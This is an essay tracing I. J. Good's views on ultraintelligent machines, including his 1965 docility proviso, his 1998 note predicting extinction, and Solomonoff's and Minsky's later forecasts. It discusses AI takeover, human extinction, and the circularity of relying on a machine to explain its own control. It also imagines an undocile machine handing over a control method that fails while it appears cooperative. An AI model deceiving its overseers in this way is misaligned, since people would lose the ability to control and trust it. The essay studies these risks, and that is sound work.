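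Proper motivation looks harder to achieve in Good's notes than in the chapter. He expected to train a brain-like machine much as one trains a baby, by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement, with talking added later. In a note on an earlier paper, he suggested that we should tend to credit a machine with judgement when it made a decision whose logic its designers didn't fully understand, and he thought reinforcement was liable to produce such decisions. Good did not connect the two remarks, but together they imply that the method meant to give the machine its motives would also make its reasoning harder to follow.

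Good came closest to considering a badly motivated machine when he imagined a selfish one that was unwilling to design its own replacement. He proposed letting it enlarge itself instead. He treated selfishness only as an obstacle to progress, but for the people living alongside it, a selfish machine that declines to grow is much safer than one allowed to grow.

Good also considered why the explosion might not happen. Above a certain number of neurons, he noted, a brain might run into insuperable problems of organisation and become "mentally unbalanced", as businesses and countries can be too large, although he found other explanations of the human evidence more acceptable. He also considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. We would then have to be satisfied with machines that are "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information, translating languages, and writing uninspired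 poetry at great speed. In that case he looked to specially bred men and women of genius for explosive progress. He thought it "odds on" that the ceiling doesn't exist, and added that if it does, it may last only until the artificially bred geniuses attack the problem. An editor's note at the end adds that some problems, such as psychical research, may be so intractable that even a very good machine would make little headway.

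Good called the machines, once people accepted their advice, an effective *deus ex machina*, the god whom ancient dramatists lowered onto the stage to rescue characters from a hopeless plot. The joke is a fair summary of the chapter, in which machines solve the problems of science and then the problems they have created themselves. The only danger he named outright was conflict between separate machines, for which he suggested a single machine under the United Nations. On this chapter alone, a reader could reasonably call him an optimist, but his note on "explosive" progress refers back to the IBM report, where the word "extermination" appears.

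### 1965: a necessary machine and a docile one

Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine. The famous passage follows soon after, in a section of about four pages on the value of ultraintelligent machines. Most of the paper's more than fifty pages are about how brains store and recall meaning, and how a machine might do the same with groups of artificial neurons.

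Most of the disagreement about the opening sentence comes from the verb "depends". A patient whose survival depends on an operation will die without it, but may also die during it. Good claimed that the machine is necessary for human survival, but not that it is sufficient, so anyone who quotes the sentence as a promise of survival is adding a claim he didn't make.

It also doesn't specify what we need saving from. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post on the paper, reproduces the note in which Good traces it to talks that began in Los Angeles in October 1962. The Cuban missile crisis happened that month, but the shared date is thin evidence that he meant nuclear war. In the chapter of the same year he had written about overpopulation and about a machine that would give political advice, so he may have had more than one danger in mind.

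The proviso comes at the end of the argument set out in the first section, after the machines have designed better machines and left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine is then "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good attached this condition only to the claim about the last invention, not to the explosion, which he thought would "unquestionably" happen. If the machine isn't docile, the explosion still happens, and people still need at least one more invention, a way to control the machine, which they may not get the chance to make.

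The word "need" is easy to overlook. The last invention that we *need* make is one that lets machines do the rest of our inventing, which could leave us at leisure, whereas the last that we *will* make is simply the one after which we stop inventing for any reason, including death.

Good's safeguard changed between 1959 and 1965. In 1959 he wanted machines to aim to serve people, and trusted them to handle the problem well if they did. By 1965 he wanted a machine that submits to control and explains how to control it. A perfectly docile machine might carry out an order that would harm people, which a machine that aimed to serve them might refuse. Good didn't comment on the change, and it may not have been deliberate. He had little time for a long reconsideration between the cheerful chapter of 1962 and the 1965 paper, whose first draft he finished in April 1963.

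The introduction gives a reason he might have wanted the machine to do the explaining. Good believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that his theory would only partly explain its behaviour. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Builders who only partly understand the first machine and can't guess how later ones will work would have trouble inventing the controls. He ended the introduction by returning to the *deus ex machina*, which man would probably construct "in his own image". In context this is mainly an engineering remark about the machine's resemblance to a brain, though the image of a god made in our likeness is not necessarily reassuring.

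### The case for hope

The opening sentence is the best evidence that Good saw the machine as a rescue, because someone who says that human survival depends on building a machine probably wants it built. He had also considered the machine an excellent investment for years. In 1962 he guessed that it would cost an enormous amount and called that cheap, and in 1965 he valued it at a million times the economist Keynes. But these are estimates of what a successful machine would be worth, and they don't show that he thought success was likely.

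At the end of the paper, Good restated his claim without the condition. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the century, and that it would be the last invention man need make, "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion'". Vinge quoted both versions in his 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. If Good had regarded docility as the main issue, the conclusion would have been the natural place to repeat it, because many readers of a long technical paper look there first. Instead he gave the explosion as the reason no further invention would be needed, though his earlier version also required the machine to be docile.

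That is weak evidence. Authors shorten claims when they restate them, and Good had stated the condition in full earlier in the same paper. He also predicted only that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", not that people would like the result.

Hopeful paraphrases of Good tend to overstate these points. In Rough Type's *The last invention*, a sardonic blog post, the explosion improves our lives "in unimaginable ways" and assures our survival. Good wrote that it would transform society and that survival depends on it. The post changes "transform" to "improve" and treats a necessary condition as a guarantee. The exaggeration is partly for effect, since the blogger is mocking this comfortable vision and goes on to raise the possibility of a machine that isn't docile. It still shows how small changes in wording can make Good seem to be promoting the technology.

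### The case for fear

The 1959 report is the strongest evidence for the fearful reading, since Good wrote plainly there that machines might exterminate the human race. He cited the report again in 1962 without withdrawing anything. A reader who knows the report has good reason to take the 1965 paper's proviso that the machine be docile as a shorter version of the same thought, that we get the benefits if the machine is docile but could be exterminated if it isn't.

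The proviso also puts humanity in an uncomfortable position, because people are to learn from the machine how to control it. In a passage from *Our Final Invention* quoted by Roanoke College, James Barrat infers that control "isn't a given" and stresses that the machine "will have to tell us itself". Good's wording supports both remarks, but it doesn't support any inference about how likely the machine is to refuse. "Docile enough" implies that a machine might fall short, but Good could set that condition without predicting that a machine would fail to meet it.

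After the proviso, Good remarked that it was curious how seldom anyone made "this point" outside science fiction, which he thought it sometimes worthwhile to take seriously. His complaint makes much better sense if "this point" was the explosion itself, or the claim that people could then stop inventing, than if it was the danger of machines getting out of control. Others had already discussed that danger outside science fiction. Turing had talked about it on the BBC in 1951. In October 1964, a few months after Good finished amending the paper, Burck (1964), *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, told readers of the business magazine *Fortune* that the human race had always dreaded destruction by its own devices, and that the computer was giving those ancient fears some reality. So the remark about science fiction is weak support for the fearful reading, even though the stories Good recommended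 were full of machines that turn on their makers.

Another objection, from the blog flyingpenguin, is to the word "docile". The blogger compares Good's proviso to men's fear that educated women would be dangerous and to the denial of schooling to enslaved people in America, and argues that the real danger is the wish to dominate, which the proviso expresses. The comparison has some force if machines can suffer, which Good thought possible in 1962. It fits less well in other respects, because the people who denied others an education wanted them to know less, whereas Good wanted the machine to be as intelligent as possible and to teach us.

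### A warning, an aside or a circle

Rough Type calls the proviso a "quick aside", and grammatically it is one. It is a subordinate clause, which Good followed with a remark about science fiction and no discussion of disobedient machines. But a subordinate clause can contain an essential condition, as in "The mushrooms are delicious, provided they aren't death caps". How alarming such a sentence is depends on how likely the condition is to fail and how bad it would be if it did. In the 1959 report, the worst case is extermination. Without an estimate of how likely that is, we can't tell whether Good was sounding an alarm or covering a remote contingency. I would call the proviso a serious condition, briefly stated, that is more than an aside but less than a warning.

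Good's condition may also fail as a safeguard. It requires the machine to be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, but a machine that does so truthfully is already to some extent under control. The safeguard is circular if we need the machine's help to control it and can rely on that help only if we already control it.

There are two ways out of the circle. One relies on Good's phrase "docile enough". Perhaps a machine needs only a little docility to explain how to control it, and those controls then secure much more. A new machine might cooperate while it is still fairly weak, and its instructions might let people keep control of it once it is much stronger. This removes the circularity, but people still need another source for the initial docility. In 1959 Good would have had them supply it by giving the machine the right aim.

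People could instead check what the machine tells them. Finding a proof can take a mathematician years, while a colleague may be able to verify it in an afternoon. If a method of control were also easier to check than to devise, people could use it without trusting the machine that devised it. If they couldn't follow the method, they would have to trust the machine, and one that wasn't docile might give them a method that doesn't work. Receiving instructions would therefore not show that Good's condition had been met, since such a machine could look just like the docile one he hoped for.

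Neither way out deals fully with the later machines. Good's condition concerns the first ultraintelligent machine, which is to tell us how to keep "it" under control. By his own account, that machine and its successors design all the rest, on principles he declined to guess. A method that controls the first machine may fail on later ones. The safeguard therefore needs either each machine to be docile enough to explain how to control the next, or one method that works for all of them. Good's condition may be necessary, but it is an incomplete plan for keeping people safe.

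### How recommendation and fear fit together

Someone can recommend the machine and fear it at once, as the example in the first section illustrated. Extending that calculation shows where the proviso fits in. The numbers here are invented and don't come from Good. Suppose that humanity has a 0.2 chance of survival without an ultraintelligent machine and a 0.5 chance with one. Building it more than doubles the chance of survival but still leaves a 0.5 chance of disaster.

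The docility proviso enters when we ask where the 0.5 comes from. It could be an average over two kinds of machine:

| Invented figures | Docile machine | Machine that isn't docile |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting this kind | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that humanity then survives | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The overall chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the chance of a docile machine is q instead of 0.5, the chance of survival with the machine is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q, which exceeds 0.2 when q is above 0.125. So on these figures it makes sense to build the machine even if it is six times as likely to be unruly as docile. We can therefore infer very little from a recommendation to build about how docile the person making it expects the machine to be.

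It is much stronger evidence of how that person sees the alternative. If the chance of survival without the machine rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and everything else stays the same, q has to exceed 0.625 before building is worthwhile. If survival without the machine is impossible, as Good's opening sentence implies when taken literally, then any chance of survival with it is an improvement. People who accept the proviso but reject the opening sentence can therefore agree with Good about machines and still reach the opposite recommendation, simply because they are more optimistic about humanity's prospects without one.

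Good made a further claim by writing "early." Suppose that ten more years of research would raise the chance of a docile machine from 0.5 to 0.75, and so the chance of surviving its arrival from 0.5 to 0.7. If r is the chance that humanity perishes during those ten years, waiting gives an overall survival chance of (1 − r) × 0.7, which is better than building now as long as r is below about 0.29. Someone who insists on early construction therefore has to believe either that the next few years are extremely dangerous or that waiting would do little to make the machine more docile. Good's 1959 proposal for a longer transition suggests a third possibility, that starting early is the way to gain time. He didn't connect that proposal to his call for early construction, so this is only a guess at how he might have reconciled them.

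In all three texts Good gave odds on what machines would achieve. He called a useful artificial brain within a century "odds on" in 1959, the absence of a ceiling "odds on" in 1962, and an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 "more probable than not" in 1965. He attached no odds to Utopia or extermination in 1959, or to proper motivation in 1962. The opening sentence of the 1965 paper and the proviso, which are the parts people quote, give no figure for survival or docility. According to Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent*, he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability, because otherwise no evidence could have changed his mind. He is therefore unlikely to have put the chance of an unruly machine at zero, but the quoted parts don't show whether he put it nearer to 1 per cent or 50.

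## Good from 1970 to 1998: did he change his mind?

By 1965 Good had described a splendid outcome and a terrible one without saying how likely either was. He lived until 2009 and kept returning to the ultraintelligent machine. In a short note in 1998 he wrote that he now suspected the machine would lead to human extinction. James Barrat, the documentary film-maker who published the note in 2013, read it as a late reversal by an optimist. Good's papers from the years in between make a complete reversal hard to believe, though he does seem to have changed his mind in some respect.

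### 1970: an association for the dangers

Good moved from Oxford to Virginia Tech in 1967. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he used the history of computers to predict their effects on society. He sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and repeated his argument that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. In the paper's abstract, he stressed the machine's "promise and dangers".

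Muehlhauser reproduces the main passages in his timeline. In one of them, Good argued that the machine deserved attention even if the chance of having it soon was small, because the repercussions would be "so enormous, good or bad". This is an argument from expected value. The benefit of preparing is roughly the chance that the machine arrives, multiplied by the difference that preparation would make. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of the machine arriving within ten years, and that a decade of study would cut the chance of its killing everyone by ten percentage points. Study then reduces the overall risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. With the world's population of about 3.7 billion in 1970, that is 3.7 million lives in expectation. (Only the population figure is real.)

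The same argument works for someone who expects the machine to be a blessing, since preparation might secure benefits as well as prevent harm. So we can't infer from "good or bad" which outcome Good thought more likely. His practical advice is more informative. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and the safeguards by 1980. He called this his main reason for raising the matter, and proposed that somebody start an association to consider it. In his abstract he gave the association a narrower job, "dealing with the dangers". In 1959 he hadn't suggested who should work on giving the machines the right aim. Nobody seems to have founded such an association by 1980. The Singularity Institute, which fits his description fairly well, was founded in 2000.

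In 1970, Good thought that being ready to switch off the power would not be enough, and that people should, "if possible", watch the machine's motivation, as they should a politician's. Motivation had also concerned him in 1959 and 1962, but in the proviso in his famous 1965 paper he asked only that the machine be docile. In this respect the 1970 paper is closer to the work from 1959 and 1962 than to the 1965 paper.

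Good also mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", based on computerised cooperation between countries, so in 1970 he still thought it worth suggesting that rival governments might cooperate this way. The name presumably plays on press-button war, the fear that a leader could start a nuclear war by pressing a button.

### Extinction and the zombie world

In the 1970 paper, Good described a gradual process in which the machines take over and people become redundant and "ultimately extinct". He had listed redundancy among the ethical problems in 1965, and here he extended it to extinction. In 1959 he had written of "extermination", which implies that the machines kill people. Extinction might have other causes, such as people having no further purpose or no children.

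Good wrote that the society of machines would carry on in a complex and interesting way, but apparently to no purpose, because nobody would be there to take an interest. If machines can't be conscious, it would be a "zombie world". In philosophy, a zombie behaves like a person but experiences nothing. Good compared this world with the many human societies in which most people have lived in misery while a few lived in luxury. He thought such a society has negative utility, where utility measures how good or bad a state of affairs is. A zombie society has zero utility, so he considered it preferable.

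Suppose, for example, that a society has 1,000 people. For 990 of them life is worse than nothing, at −1 each, and the other ten enjoy themselves enormously, at +20 each. The total is −990 + 200, or −790. In the zombie world nobody feels anything, so the total is zero. For the human society to match that, the ten would each need a life worth +99.

This reasoning assumes that we can add up the value of different people's lives, that some lives are worse than no life at all, and that nothing matters unless somebody experiences it. Someone who thinks that knowledge or beauty has value even when nobody experiences it would see value in the machines' complex society, and someone who thinks that humanity's survival matters in itself would count its loss against the machines. Good didn't defend these assumptions in the passage, and he hedged his reasoning with "perhaps" and "it seems to me".

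The comparison shows that Good did not consider extinction the worst possible outcome, but it does not follow that he was content with it. He chose an unusually bad kind of society for his comparison, and by the same reasoning the zombie world is worse than any society in which life is on the whole worth living. He also specified that miserable societies have negative utility only "while in the condition described", and societies can improve. A society that spends a century at −1 a year and the next thousand years at +1 has a total utility of +900, which extinction at the outset would have prevented.

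Good's figure of zero also leaves out how people would die. A violent takeover would cause a great deal of suffering first. And the figure applies only if machines are unconscious, which Good had doubted in 1962. If machines can feel pleasure and pain, a world of them might be much better or much worse than ours.

### 1982: build it first and ask it afterwards

Designing a machine to serve human beings requires some idea of what serving them involves. Good passed over this difficulty in 1959 but took it up in a 1982 paper on ethical machines. He wrote that after 2,500 years the philosophical problems were "nowhere near solution", and asked whether people would have to solve them before they could design an adequate ethical machine. He answered that one approach that "cannot be ruled out" was to produce an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve them.

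In his timeline, Muehlhauser summarises this as the idea that we "may need" to build the machine first. Good's claim was weaker, because he said only that nobody could rule the approach out. In this passage he neither recommended it nor estimated its chances.

In 1965 Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the century, which in 1982 was 18 years away. Philosophers had not agreed on ethics in 2,500 years and were unlikely to do so in another 18. If Good still believed his forecast, he had reason to expect the machine to arrive before philosophers agreed, whether or not that was the right order.

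Good's 1982 suggestion that the machine work out the ethics it ought to follow resembles his 1965 proviso that it be docile enough to tell people how to control it. In both cases, people rely on the machine for something they need in order to make it safe. But the 1982 approach also depends on the 1965 condition. Until the machine delivers its answer, it is ultraintelligent and has no settled ethics, so something else must keep it harmless and truthful, and the obvious candidate is docility.

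The machine's answer would also be harder to check. Engineers could try out a proposed method of control on a weaker machine, but they could test a proposed theory of ethics only against the moral judgements that people already make. They would learn little from a theory that agreed with all of those judgements, and if it disagreed with some, they would have to decide whether the machine had made a moral discovery, made a mistake or set out to deceive them. For example, a machine that calculated utility as Good did in 1970, but ignored his qualification about societies that improve, might conclude that a miserable human society ought to be replaced by an empty one.

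The approach still has some merit. People might be able to check the machine's reasoning step by step, as they would a proof. Good also asked only for an "adequate" ethical machine, and a machine might behave decently without having solved any philosophical problems, as plenty of people do. But if so, its designers may not need to wait for an answer from an ultraintelligent machine, and could try to make the first such machine behave decently from the start.

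### The note of 1998

The IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998. His acceptance speech was supposed to include a biography. According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, Good submitted one, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. After Good's death, Barrat went to Virginia to talk to Good's friends and got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, who had been Good's assistant since 1980.

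Good wrote the biography playfully and in the third person. He quoted the 1965 paper's opening sentence about survival, noted that he had written it during the Cold War, and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought that international competition meant we cannot prevent the machines from taking over. He added, "He thinks we are lemmings", and repeated his old line that man would probably construct the *deus ex machina* in his own image.

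In 1965 Good claimed that human survival depended on the early construction of the machine. In 1998 he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". Taken literally, the new sentence implies that people would never die out without the machine, which Good can hardly have believed. He presumably meant that building it would probably be enough to cause human extinction. Both this and the 1965 claim could be true, in which case humanity is doomed with or without the machine. But Good wanted to replace the old claim rather than add to it, so he seems to have given up the idea that the machine would save us.

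He was more confident about the takeover than about the extinction, since he "thinks" that we can't prevent the takeover and only "suspects" the extinction. He had also separated the two in 1970, when he imagined people dying out some time after the machines took over. He gave no advice in the passage, and there may be none worth giving if competition makes a takeover inevitable. He showed his low opinion of the prospect by comparing us to lemmings, which in popular legend follow one another over a cliff. The image suits a race in which each country builds the machine because the others are building it.

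The line about a *deus ex machina* in our own image also sounds more worrying here. In 1965 it was mainly a remark about engineering, but here it follows a sentence comparing us to lemmings. Good did not change the words, though, and he may have repeated them only because he was fond of them.

### Barrat's reading

Barrat had always grouped Good with optimists like Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author who expects the singularity to go well, because Good had written that human survival depended on the machine and had seen computing machines help defeat Germany. Barrat therefore called the note a "late-in-the-game U-turn" and concluded that he and Good now agreed that the intelligence explosion would not end well.

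The best evidence for a reversal is Good's own wording. He wrote that he "now" suspected extinction, assigned the old sentence to the Cold War, and replaced its most important word with the opposite. He would have had no reason to do this if he thought his views had stayed the same. Pendleton had also told Barrat, before she found the note, that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. In the note, though, he revised only his view of how the explosion would end, and wrote nothing against the idea that machines would design better machines.

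Barrat's account of Good starts too late. Barrat dates Good's study of the perceptron to 1960 and traces the idea from there, through talks two years later, to the 1965 paper. But Good was lecturing on perceptrons by 1958, and his 1959 report already warned of extermination. Barrat mentions neither that warning nor the 1970 paper. Good appears to have reversed his view only if we read just the opening sentence of the 1965 paper and the 1998 note.

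Barrat's own reading of the 1965 paper also counts against a complete reversal. Earlier in the same chapter, he takes the docility proviso to show that Good was "acutely aware" that superintelligent machines "could blow up in our faces". That is a strange description of an optimist, and it fits better with a man who recommended building the machine because he thought the alternative was worse.

The argument from Good's war work is also weak, and Barrat admits that the codebreaking did not lead directly to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good's life could just as easily have made him fearful. He was Jewish, his father had escaped pogroms in Poland, and Good's friend Golde Holtzman told Barrat that the Holocaust was one of three things that stirred Good's feelings. He had very likely thought about extermination well before 1998. In the 1960s he also advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: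 A Space Odyssey*, a film in which a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew.

### What may have changed

If Good had seen the danger all along, he may have changed his estimate of how likely it was, or his view of the alternative. The invented figures from the previous section help to separate these two possibilities. In that example, humanity's chance of surviving with the machine was 0.1 + 0.8q, where q is the chance that the machine is docile.

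| Invented figures | Survival without the machine | Chance of a docile machine | Survival with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The world looks safer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Docility looks less likely | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

At the starting point, building the machine improves humanity's chances. In the other two rows it worsens them, for different reasons. A person can turn against the machine because the world looks safer, without having learned anything new about machines.

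Good's remark about the Cold War fits this explanation. If he feared a nuclear war in the early 1960s, the machine may have seemed the best way to avoid one, and by 1998 the Soviet Union no longer existed. The remark also suggests what he thought people needed saving from, which he hadn't specified in 1965, although a comment made 33 years later is weak evidence. He was thinking about war at the time, since Chessprogramming wiki's *Jack Good* lists his article "The probability of war", published in a statistical journal in 1966.

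But a safer world can't be the whole explanation. As the table shows, it changes the case for building the machine but not the forecast of what happens afterwards, and in the note Good made a forecast. Either he had come to think the machine more dangerous, or he had always thought it rather unlikely to turn out well and was now willing to admit it.

Good thought we can't prevent a takeover because of international competition, and this is the clearest difference between his later and earlier views. In 1962 he had suggested a single machine under the United Nations, and in 1970 he had proposed press-button peace and an association to deal with the dangers. In 1998 he proposed nothing similar. He seems to have lost whatever confidence he had that governments would cooperate, which is a change in his view of states more than of machines. Countries in a race might also spend less time making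 their machines docile, which would lower q.

It is a little odd that Good blamed competition in 1998, after the Cold War had ended, but not at the height of that rivalry. Perhaps he had hoped that countries would cooperate once it ended, and then saw that they went on competing. Or he may never have expected much of them. He could have suggested the 1962 scheme without believing that anyone would adopt it, since he made the suggestion partly in fun.

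The best reading of Good's writings is that he changed his mind about the odds. From 1959 onwards he thought the machine might save people or destroy them. By 1998 he considered destruction more likely than he had once implied, citing competition between nations. "U-turn" fairly describes his reversal of the 1965 paper's opening sentence, but it exaggerates the change in his overall thinking.

### How much the note can prove

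The only evidence for all this is a few sentences that we have only through Barrat, who printed them with an omission and some words of his own in brackets. There is no particular reason to doubt that the note is genuine, but Pendleton's account does not quite confirm it independently. She took some time to remember when Good had changed his mind, and the occasion turned out to be the award, so she may have been remembering the note.

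The Chessprogramming wiki quotes part of Good's acceptance speech for the same award. In it he writes in the first person about his 1948 letters to Turing, which discussed resonance circuits in the brain and machines that play chess. The quoted part neither confirms nor contradicts the note. Good recalls asking in 1951, as a "facetious question", whether an early computer would display chess positions on its monitoring tubes, and says the question is no longer at all facetious. So he knew from experience that a joke of his could turn out to be a sensible forecast.

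Good liked jokes, which affects how seriously we should take the note. He drove a car with the licence plate 007 IJG, and he had a theory that God provides more coincidences the more one doubts Her existence. The lemmings and the swapped word are in the same spirit. The sentence about international competition isn't obviously a joke, because it gives a sensible reason. Good also submitted the note for a public ceremony, so he must have been willing for an audience to hear it.

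Good helped to develop the Bayes factor, a tool for weighing evidence of this kind. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability if the claim is false. Suppose that before reading the note you put the chance that the elderly Good expected extinction at 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. If expecting extinction made him ten times as likely to write the note, the odds become 10 to 4, a probability of about 0.71. If you think he might well have written it for fun, and make the factor 3, the odds become 3 to 4, a probability of about 0.43. Either factor should raise your estimate considerably, but only the larger one makes it more likely than not that he expected extinction.

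By the same test, we can learn little from a later document that might seem to contradict the note. In March 2005, when Good was 88, Virginia Tech reissued the 1965 paper as a technical report. The abstract in the university's record is Good's original introduction, with "survival" still in the first sentence and no mention of extinction. A reprint normally keeps the author's words whether or not he still believes them, so the Bayes factor is close to 1, and the reprint hardly changes the odds that Good had gone back to his old opinion or had never left it. The reprint matters more for its effect on his reputation, because it recirculated the hopeful sentence under his university's name while his correction stayed among his papers until Barrat published it eight years later.

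## Solomonoff, Minsky, Moravec and Vinge, 1983 to 1993

As Good grew more pessimistic about the machine, four other writers in the United States took up the same idea. They mostly agreed with him that machines would overtake people, but they disagreed about what could go wrong. Ray Solomonoff worried that people would misuse the results. Marvin Minsky worried that the machines would pursue the wrong goals, and Vernor Vinge worried that nobody could foresee or control what followed. Hans Moravec thought machines might well replace us, but he was not sure that this would be bad.

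### Solomonoff puts a date on infinity

Solomonoff had a degree in physics and had spent most of his career on inductive inference, the problem of how a machine can learn general rules from examples. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, divided the history of AI into seven milestones. Milestone A was the Dartmouth summer meeting of 1956, from which he dated modern research. The other six were still to come:

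| Milestone | What it requires | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| B | A general theory of problem solving, creative work included | In 1 to 50 years, more probably 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | Roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields the machine is designed for | A few years after C and D |
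| F | The capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
| G | Many times that capacity | About 11 years after F |

Researchers had already tried to reach Milestone C. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early AI program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had done well in several fields but had not found good rules of thumb for itself, though Lenat remained optimistic. So by 1985 there was some discouraging evidence about the first step of Good's loop.

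The runaway in Solomonoff's forecast doesn't start until Milestone F, and it comes from the number of machines. Training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive, but copying its memory into the next would cost very little. The computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling about every four years, thanks to at most a few thousand creative scientists and engineers. He reasoned that if artificial computer scientists came to equal the human ones in number, the doubling would take two years.

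In the simplest version of the argument, designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, the two after that take six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., approaches four years but never reaches it. After ten doublings the computers are 1,024 times as fast, and the infinitely many doublings that remain must all fit into about a day and a half.

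This result depends on each doubling taking the same amount of work. If each takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, and the limit moves out to eight years. If each takes twice as much, every doubling lasts two years, so growth is exponential and there is no limit.

Solomonoff used two equations instead of a series. He let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, and set both to 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending on artificial computer scientists, and t is time in years:

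- dc/dt = Rx, so the community grows faster when people spend more or when each dollar buys more.
- d(ln x)/dt = Ac, so a larger community improves computers at a faster percentage rate. He set A at 0.1733, which makes x double every four years if c stays at 1.

Together they give dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2. Because c is squared, doubling a large community more than doubles its growth rate, and c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive R. R = 1 means spending enough in a year, at the starting price, to match the whole human community. Solomonoff calculated that c would then become infinite in 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51, so cutting the budget by 99 per cent delays it by only about 17 years. (Solving the equation exactly shortens each time by less than two months.)

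He estimated that hardware with the power of a human brain might cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on is the case R = 0.1, which puts infinity at about 2036.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, writing that infinities in science usually show that the equations have broken down. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past gains had needed radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits, and for those not yet discovered, he said, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He called infinity "a bit high" and instead estimated growth by a factor of at least 100 in those 11 years.

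Good's argument needed machines that were better designers than any human, whereas Solomonoff's equations would hold even if no machine were cleverer than the person it was modelled on, as long as there were enough machines and they kept making computers cheaper. He added greater intelligence in an afterthought, suggesting that one large machine would be far more productive than separate scientists with the same total capacity, because its parts could communicate much better than people can by talking.

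### Future shock

In his most frightening passage, Solomonoff considered how a scientific community a hundred times the existing size would affect everyone else. He listed some products of the previous hundred years, including relativity, cars, quantum mechanics, fission power, fusion bombs and lasers. A person might need years to understand any one of these, and he asked his readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year. He added that even after decades, people still used nuclear energy badly. As a weapon, it had achieved neither military goals "nor security of any sort".

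Solomonoff proposed that the machines help by explaining each new technology in terms people understand. If a technology couldn't be explained, he thought we would be foolish to use it. That rule is sensible for one person, but it protects the rest of us only if everybody follows it. He also thought machines could predict the results of social policies. This is the strongest passage for hope, because he expected the machines of Milestone G to have much better models of society and far more computing power, and so to make much better predictions than before.

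Solomonoff imagined a case in which the machine could predict either that many people would be hurt or that nobody would, and either prediction would come true once it was public, much as a forecast of a bank run can cause one. He wanted the machine to have "ethical guidelines" for choosing between the two, or a human intermediary to decide which to publish, though this would give the intermediary a great deal of power.

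That is as close as he came to asking what goals a machine should have. He worried that people might bias a prediction by feeding the machine selected data, but he did not consider that a machine might bias its predictions to serve its own goals. He ends by promising a future "far more exciting than the wildest eras of the past". This is less cheerful than it sounds, because wild eras are often hard to live through, and he had just warned that people might not use even good predictions wisely. He was confident that the technology would arrive but much less sure that people would use it well.

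### Minsky: a servant that chooses the means

In his afterword to *True Names*, Vinge's 1981 novella, Minsky asked the question about goals that Solomonoff had passed over. Kelly (2010), in *Singular Visionary*, describes the novella's setting as a kind of cyberspace where people operate behind elaborate personae among automated agents. Muehlhauser, in *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s*, dates the original afterword to 1983. Minsky dated a later copy 1 October 1984 and then revised it considerably for the web, but his main warning is in all three versions.

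In *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984), Minsky began with the hopeful prediction that "the days of programming as we know it are numbered". Instead of writing out procedures step by step, people would express what they wanted through gestures and examples, and immense programs that understood their intentions would write the code. Users would no longer need to know how their programs worked, and could go back to thinking about their own wants and needs.

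Minsky saw danger in the same arrangement. When you let a servant choose how to reach your goal, having more methods available gives it more ways to go wrong. You may not learn that it misinterpreted the goal until it is too late to turn back. One of his examples was *The Monkey's Paw*, by W. W. Jacobs, in which a couple wish for money and receive it as compensation for the death of their son.

Minsky doubted that we have clear wishes, which would limit how much a better way of stating them could help. He thought that no one has a pure inner self with unmixed intentions, though people like to say that they know what they want and just can't express it. If he was right, even a machine that understood us perfectly would sometimes fail to satisfy us, because we want several incompatible things.

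Minsky saw "the ultimate risk" in programs that pursue goals and also make themselves more powerful by learning and "self-evolution". He thought people would build them partly out of laziness, to save themselves the effort of working out their own desires. He asked whether you wouldn't use the first of a genie's three wishes to be told what you want most. With such powerful machines, he wrote, it would take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for them to place their goals ahead of ours.

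In 1982, Good suggested that people might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it about ethics. In this passage, Minsky described the same wish to let the machine decide what we want, and called it a temptation.

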